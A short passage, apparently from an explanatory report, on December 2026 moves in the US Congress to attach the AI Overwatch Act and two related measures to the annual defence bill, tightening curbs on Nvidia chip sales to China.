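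In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, with few changes. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law in this form, a later president would find it harder to open sales to China by changing a BIS rule, as the Trump administration did for the H200.
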